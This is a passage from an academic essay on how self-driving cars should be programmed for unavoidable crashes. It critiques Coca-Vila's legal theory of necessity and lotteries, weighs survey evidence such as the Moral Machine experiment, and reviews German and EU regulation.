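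Coca-Vila needs to show that letting a stranger starve is as bad as strangling him. The example of the mother doesn't show this, because she has a special duty to feed her child. But he can still explain why the surgeon may not take the kidney. The patient is the *dominus* of his own illness, and the man in the waiting room has nothing to do with it.

He could have made another argument, based on how self-driving cars work. A car that constantly controls its steering and speed has no obvious way of doing nothing. In the cyclist case, it has already started to swerve when it detects the old man. If it holds its new course, it kills him, and if it steers back, it kills the ten. Anyone who gives priority to omissions has to decide which course counts as the omission, and the choice looks arbitrary.

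The Spanish criminal lawyer Cuello Contreras (2022) defends the traditional view in *Los límites de la normativización del Derecho penal en situaciones de necesidad*, a long review of Coca-Vila's book on conflicting duties. He thinks the system of autonomy and solidarity is better organised than the older mixture of criteria, but argues that at decisive points it still relies on weighing interests and on the priority of the duty to refrain. One of his examples is the father who may not kill a stranger to save his son. It isn't a strong one, because Coca-Vila can again say that the stranger was never in danger.

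Cuello Contreras also believes that the traditional model handles the tailgating case just as well, because both victims are already exposed to the danger and a driver choosing whether to brake isn't acting in order to kill either of them. That may be right, but the result then depends on who was already exposed to the danger rather than on the distinction between acts and omissions.

Cuello Contreras's more serious objection is that nobody can have a legal duty to kill one person in order to save another. He says Coca-Vila's theory might seem to require actively sacrificing people who cause a danger, but that Coca-Vila doesn't intend this. In the article on cars, however, Coca-Vila does require it, since the car *must* steer towards the ten. Cuello Contreras would rather treat many of these supposed duties as permissions, so that a person who chose the other course might also be acting lawfully.

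That flexibility is humane towards a driver on trial, but it helps a programmer little, because the programmer has to make the car do one thing or the other. If the law permits both, the manufacturer decides, which Coca-Vila wanted to prevent.

### Drawing lots

In the tailgating case, Coca-Vila finds the pedestrian and the motorcyclist equally careless and their interests equal. He treats both as *domini* and calls them a community of danger, a term lawyers usually reserve for situations in which everyone will die unless somebody is sacrificed, as when an overloaded balloon is about to crash. Here only one person would die whatever happened, but he thinks their legal positions are the same.

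Coca Vila (2018) explains in *Réplica a “¿Disolución de colisiones de deberes jurídicos?”, por Alejandra Verde* that the law can't demand the impossible in such a tie. A father who can reach only one of his two drowning children has a single duty, to save one or the other, and he fulfils it whichever child he saves.

According to Cuello Contreras, the book lets the person under the duty choose freely. But for cars, Coca-Vila insists on a lottery, because it gives each person an equal chance and prevents a programmer from favouring one race or sex. Unlike a person in an emergency, a car always has time to draw lots. It also acts on the result automatically, so nobody can tamper with it.

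These are good reasons not to let programmers pick victims by personal characteristics. But a fixed rule such as "always brake for a pedestrian" would also prevent that, and road users could adapt to it. Coca-Vila himself relies on a duty to behave predictably when he discusses changing lanes.

His three-stage test also seems to favour braking. The car will foreseeably hit the pedestrian unless it brakes. Braking is lawful, and people expect a car to brake when somebody steps into the road. Drivers have to keep their distance because the vehicle in front may brake suddenly. If the children in the braking lane are the *domini* because cars predictably go there, the motorcyclist should be the *dominus* here, and the car should brake without drawing lots.

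With one person on each side, the lottery at least costs no extra lives. That changes when the groups are unequal. Coca-Vila considers a tie between two pedestrians and one motorcyclist, and he would still give each side an even chance. The philosopher John Broome and others have defended a weighted lottery, which would give the two pedestrians a 2/3 chance of escaping. The expected numbers of deaths are

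$$\text{even chances: } \tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1.5$$

$$\text{weighted chances: } \tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 2=\tfrac43$$

and 1 if the car always saves the two. The gap grows with the size of the group. With ten people against one, even chances cost 5.5 expected deaths and weighted chances about 1.8, while always saving the ten costs 1.

Coca-Vila rejects the weighted lottery because he sees no way to justify worse odds to the person who happens to be alone. But suppose the car gives each of the three people one ticket, draws one, and saves the winner along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. The motorcyclist's ticket is as likely to be drawn as anyone else's, and his chance of survival is lower only because he can't be saved together with either of the others. This procedure treats people as individuals and never adds up their lives, so it is hard to see why someone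 with Coca-Vila's views should reject it.

### The rider without a helmet

In the helmet case, the missing helmet didn't cause the danger, so the unprotected rider isn't responsible for it in the way the ten young adults are. He is the *dominus* because the car is heading for him, while the other rider is in a separate lane. Ordinarily he could pass the danger on if his interest substantially outweighed the other rider's. Coca-Vila considers three ways of taking the missing helmet into account.

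The car could ignore one rider's failure to wear a helmet and hit the other rider, who is wearing one and would suffer only mild injuries. But if both men had worn helmets, both would have faced mild injuries and the car would have had to stay in its lane. Ignoring the missing helmet would therefore improve the negligent rider's legal position at the other's expense. Alternatively, the car could treat the unprotected rider as if he were wearing a helmet, stay in its lane and kill him. Coca-Vila considers this too harsh, because even an attacker keeps some claim to solidarity.

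As a compromise, Coca-Vila lets the unprotected rider keep a limited right of necessity. The rider may pass the danger on only to save a *vastly* greater interest. His life vastly outweighs the mild injuries the protected rider would suffer, so the car should hit the protected rider. But if the protected rider faced even a broken bone, the car would have to stay in its lane and the unprotected rider would die.

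It is hard to see how the test produces that last result, since a life matters far more than a broken arm. Coca-Vila seems to apply a different rule, which limits how much a careful person must suffer for a careless one, however much the careless one stands to lose. Such a limit would fit his idea of solidarity, but he would have to explain why a fracture exceeds it. Under a rule that counts deaths, the car would still hit the protected rider, so the two rules agree only on the case as he first describes it.

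Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, had already discussed a car programmed to hit a rider with a helmet rather than one without. He noted that many people would find this unfair, because the car would target those who had paid for safety. Coca-Vila takes him to be worried about incentives and gives three answers. Riding without a helmet remains a punishable offence. The injured rider can claim compensation from the man whose life he saved. And a rider without a helmet can't count on being spared, because he will die if the other rider faces anything worse than a minor injury.

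These answers probably deal with the incentive to ride without a helmet. Few riders would leave their helmets at home because of such a rare kind of crash, when a helmet protects them in all the others. Only the right to compensation does much to reduce the unfairness, because it makes the careless rider pay for the injury, though the careful rider still suffers it.

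## Do public opinion and German law support minimising deaths?

Most of the evidence is newer than Coca-Vila's article, which went online in January 2017 and appeared in print in March 2018. The results of the Moral Machine, an online survey with millions of participants, came out in October 2018, and Germany's rules for self-driving cars date from 2017 onwards. Coca-Vila knew the Moral Machine only as a website, which he mentions in a note as an example of the kind of ethical questionnaire an owner might fill in to set up a car.

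Coca-Vila objects to any such survey. He argues that the car's task is to resolve the conflict as fairly as possible, and that we can't learn what is fair from a description of what people do or want, often irrationally. So a large majority for minimising deaths would not change his mind. But he also wants a legislature to enact his rule and expects people to buy the cars, so he can't ignore public opinion altogether.

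### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents, each paid 25 cents for taking part. *Science* published the paper in 2016, and Coca-Vila cites it.

In one survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, with 451 participants, approval of the sacrifice rose with the number of people it would save. On average, only 23 per cent approved when it would save a single pedestrian.

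People were much less keen to own such a car. In a third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Among 393 people asked about a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with the law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the spread of safer cars. They add that these were first reactions to a new issue and might not last.

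Coca-Vila also proposes a compulsory rule, but not a utilitarian one. The surveys don't test support for his rule, because they described a law that minimised deaths. They still give him some reason to worry. His rule lets the occupant die in the pavement case to spare one pedestrian, and few participants approved of sacrificing a passenger for one person. The comparison isn't exact, since people may see a difference between a car that must leave the road to hit a pedestrian and one that is already heading for her.

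Another result is worse for Coca-Vila. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several crash algorithms. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well, both as the moral choice and as a car to buy, but one that swerved into a pedestrian to save one other scored badly. So participants objected to shifting a danger onto somebody for no gain, but they set that objection aside when swerving saved more lives, which Coca-Vila says the law may not do.

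### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the experiment's website saw a car with two possible courses, each of which would kill somebody, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 such crashes.

The researchers varied nine attributes at once. The victims could be people or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. They could be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. The car could stay on course or swerve. The researchers then estimated how much each attribute mattered, averaging over all the others. For the number of victims, the measure is

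$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{larger group}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{smaller group}) = 0.51.$$

One of the two groups always survives, so a difference of 0.51 means that players spared the larger group roughly three times in four. The preference for people over pets was slightly stronger, at 0.58, and the preference for the young over the old was slightly weaker, at 0.49. The preferences for people who crossed legally and for people of high status were both 0.35. The other four preferences were 0.16 or less.

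The sample is very large but not representative, because the participants were internet users who chose to visit the site. Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries took part for the researchers to identify a distinct African pattern. Preferences also varied in strength between regions. For example, players in a group of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries gave much less weight to youth than players elsewhere.

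The figure for legal crossing is the closest the experiment comes to Coca-Vila's idea that people must answer for the dangers they create. Players cared about legal crossing, but less than about the number of people saved. Each figure is an average over all the other attributes, so it doesn't show what players did when the larger group was also at fault. The results therefore don't show that players would reject his verdict against the ten careless young adults in the cyclist case.

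### If people may choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that an attribute should not matter. A player must choose whether a man or a woman dies, even if she thinks a car should ignore sex.

They asked how cars should be programmed, taking each attribute separately. Their samples roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. Half the participants had to choose a side, while the others could also choose to treat both sides equally. Of those who had to choose a side, 87.7 per cent would save women rather than men, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

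Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the team behind the Moral Machine, pointed out in *Reply to* that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, which made equal treatment sound better than it was. One could just as accurately describe it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and run a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the attribute in question.

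Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, set out the results for numbers and age:

| Share who would save | Forced to choose | Equal treatment offered | Equal treatment reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| The young | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |

Support for saving the young falls well below half when people can decline to choose. Support for saving more people also falls, but remains a clear majority under both wordings. The table in Bigman and Gray's supplement wrongly gives the 81.6 per cent figure for equal treatment, which led Hölzer to suspect that Paulo and Kirchmair had misread the figure. Bigman confirmed to Paulo and colleagues that the table reverses the numbers.

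Awad and colleagues also let players adjust a slider for each attribute after a session, with equal treatment in the middle, and 585,531 did so. Most still favoured the young, the larger group and people crossing legally. Their preference for people of high status disappeared, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign that the original choices revealed a bias players wouldn't endorse. But each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier answers, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that some players were reluctant to contradict themselves.

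All this leaves little support for the claim that the public wants cars to rank people by sex or status, and the evidence on age is mixed. Coca-Vila forbids such ranking, so Bigman and Gray's participants largely agree with him on this point, but most disagree with him about numbers. Only 17.9 per cent wanted the car to choose without considering how many people would die, which is close to what he recommends when nobody has a better legal claim. Even that figure may overstate his support, because Paulo and colleagues doubt that people who choose equal treatment have a lottery in mind. Those people might change their minds if told that a lottery would kill the larger group about half the time.

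Public opinion supports Coca-Vila more on fault. In the reworded study, 53.1 per cent still wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Apart from the number of people, this was the only attribute for which a majority did not choose equal treatment. But Bigman and Gray asked about numbers and obeying the law separately, so nobody had to choose between saving ten people who broke the law and one who obeyed it.

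### Should a legislature follow the majority?

The British philosopher John Harris dismissed the Moral Machine in terms Coca-Vila might have used. He compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that expert opinion is no more reliable. Studies have found that the order and wording of the cases also sway professional philosophers' judgements. A democratic legislature may also take account of what people want, provided the resulting law is constitutional.

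In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviewed, Paulo and Kirchmair propose judging a policy by how well it fits both public preferences and the leading moral theories. Researchers would first screen the preferences for bias, for example by offering an equality option. Where the result is unclear, they would also consider human rights. The result is unclear for age because the surveys conflict and so do the theories, since Kantians forbid distinctions by age while utilitarians would favour the young. The right not to suffer discrimination then favours ignoring age.

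This is a reasonable way to use surveys, and it answers the complaint that they merely record prejudice. But it is less helpful on the question that divides Coca-Vila from his opponents. The public favours saving the larger group, while the theories conflict. Human rights can't easily settle the question, because the dispute is partly about what the right to life permits. Hölzer adds that Paulo and Kirchmair hardly explain how to weigh theory against opinion when the two conflict.

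Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think the surveys ask a moral question when they should ask a political one. For them, a moral question is about how an individual should treat other people's interests, while a political question is about a community's goals and its means of achieving them. What a driver should do when her brakes fail is a moral question, but how the law should program every car is a political one. People disagree deeply about morality, so polling their moral judgements gives a legislature another problem to solve.

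Coca-Vila would welcome the point that a crash algorithm is a public rule rather than a driver's decision. He couldn't accept the rest of the theory, because Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues let each community choose and rank its own goals, and a community could make minimising road deaths its goal. Coca-Vila thinks a liberal legal order must protect the pedestrian on the pavement from that decision.

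### The hijacked aircraft and the Ethics Commission

A 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court strongly supports Coca-Vila's claim that one person's right to life doesn't weaken when more people stand to gain from her death. The court struck down a law that would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments.

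It is less certain how far the ruling applies to self-driving cars. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that shooting down an aircraft is a targeted killing, whereas a crash algorithm distributes risks among road users. This distinction is fair when a car chooses between two uncertain collisions, but weaker when the car is almost certain to kill a bystander it would otherwise have missed. A rule enacted by the legislature would also make the state responsible for the rule's victims, much as the state would have been responsible for the aircraft's passengers.

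In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Eric Hilgendorf, whom Coca-Vila lists among the supporters of the lesser-evil principle, led its working group on unavoidable harm. The commission reported in 2017, after Coca-Vila's article had appeared online.

Its Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and adds, "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." Coca-Vila holds the same position. But the rule's next sentence allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In its explanation, the commission accepts a version of the ex ante argument, provided the programming lowers everyone's risk equally. It still refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

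The commission's members disagreed most about cases where several lives are already in danger. Kirchmair illustrates these with a puzzle the German jurist Josef Kohler published in 1915. A driver can no longer stop and has people ahead of him and on both sides, so he will kill somebody whichever way he steers. The commission thought minimising harm might be permissible here. Coca-Vila would draw lots if everyone's legal position were the same.

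Under the final part of Rule 9, people who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This supports Coca-Vila's verdict in the pavement case but counts against him in the braking-lane case. He would answer that anyone in the lane is a *dominus*, but it is hard to see how two children playing in the sand help to create the risks of traffic.

The commission also doubted that anyone could write a general rule for dilemmas, as Coca-Vila tried to do. According to Rule 8, genuine dilemmas depend on the actual situation, and nobody can standardise them or program a car to handle them in an ethically unquestionable way. The commission agreed with him that the excuse a court may grant a driver can't be turned into a program. He concluded that the law needs a general rule, whereas the commission saw it as a reason to be cautious about having one.

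### What the 2021 Act leaves undecided

The Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that is "designed to avoid and reduce harm" and gives human life the highest priority. If harm to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh those lives further "on the basis of personal characteristics".

Coca-Vila's scheme fits the priority of life over property and the ban on ranking people, but the way he counts the likely severity of an injury may conflict with the ban. He notes that the same collision may kill an elderly person but not a young athlete. A car that used age to estimate severity might break the German ban even if it valued both lives equally. Considering fault would not break it, at least on a natural reading, because crossing a road carelessly is conduct and not a personal characteristic.

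Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it didn't require cars to save the greater number. The duty to reduce harm could support counting lives, but the Act doesn't specify whether a car may kill one person to save five. Kirchmair complains that this leaves the decision to manufacturers, which is what Coca-Vila wanted to avoid. Manufacturers may have less freedom than this suggests, since the general law of necessity still applies and most German legal scholars think human dignity forbids sacrificing some lives to save others. A manufacturer who programmed a car to hit a bystander would be taking a considerable legal risk.

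Kirchmair would fill the gap in the other direction, arguing that the state's duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights may favour the larger group. He accepts, though, that Article 2 neither requires nor forbids such a rule and that only the Strasbourg court can settle this. He also argues that the law already distinguishes between one death and many, because it punishes genocide differently from murder. This example gives him little support, because the intention to destroy a group, not the number of victims, distinguishes genocide from murder.

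Later rules add detail but do not settle whether the number of deaths should count. After a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first, a German decree of 2022 barred cars from prioritising the protection of their occupants over that of people outside. An EU regulation of August 2022 on fully automated vehicles contains much the same rule. Both exclude the passenger-first algorithm that Coca-Vila rejects, but neither goes as far as he does in the pavement case, since a car that drew lots between the occupant and the pedestrian would arguably prioritise neither. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how vulnerable each road user is, which favours the rider without a helmet. Hölzer's account of German law, published in December 2025, gives the Act's three requirements unchanged.

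Hölzer also points to a United Nations regulation, binding in the EU, on systems that keep a car in its lane and can hand control back to a driver. Such a car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking and doesn't cause a collision with another road user. The regulation makes no exception for a less serious collision. In the helmet case, such a car would have to brake in its own lane and hit the unprotected rider, even though swerving would have injured the other man only mildly.
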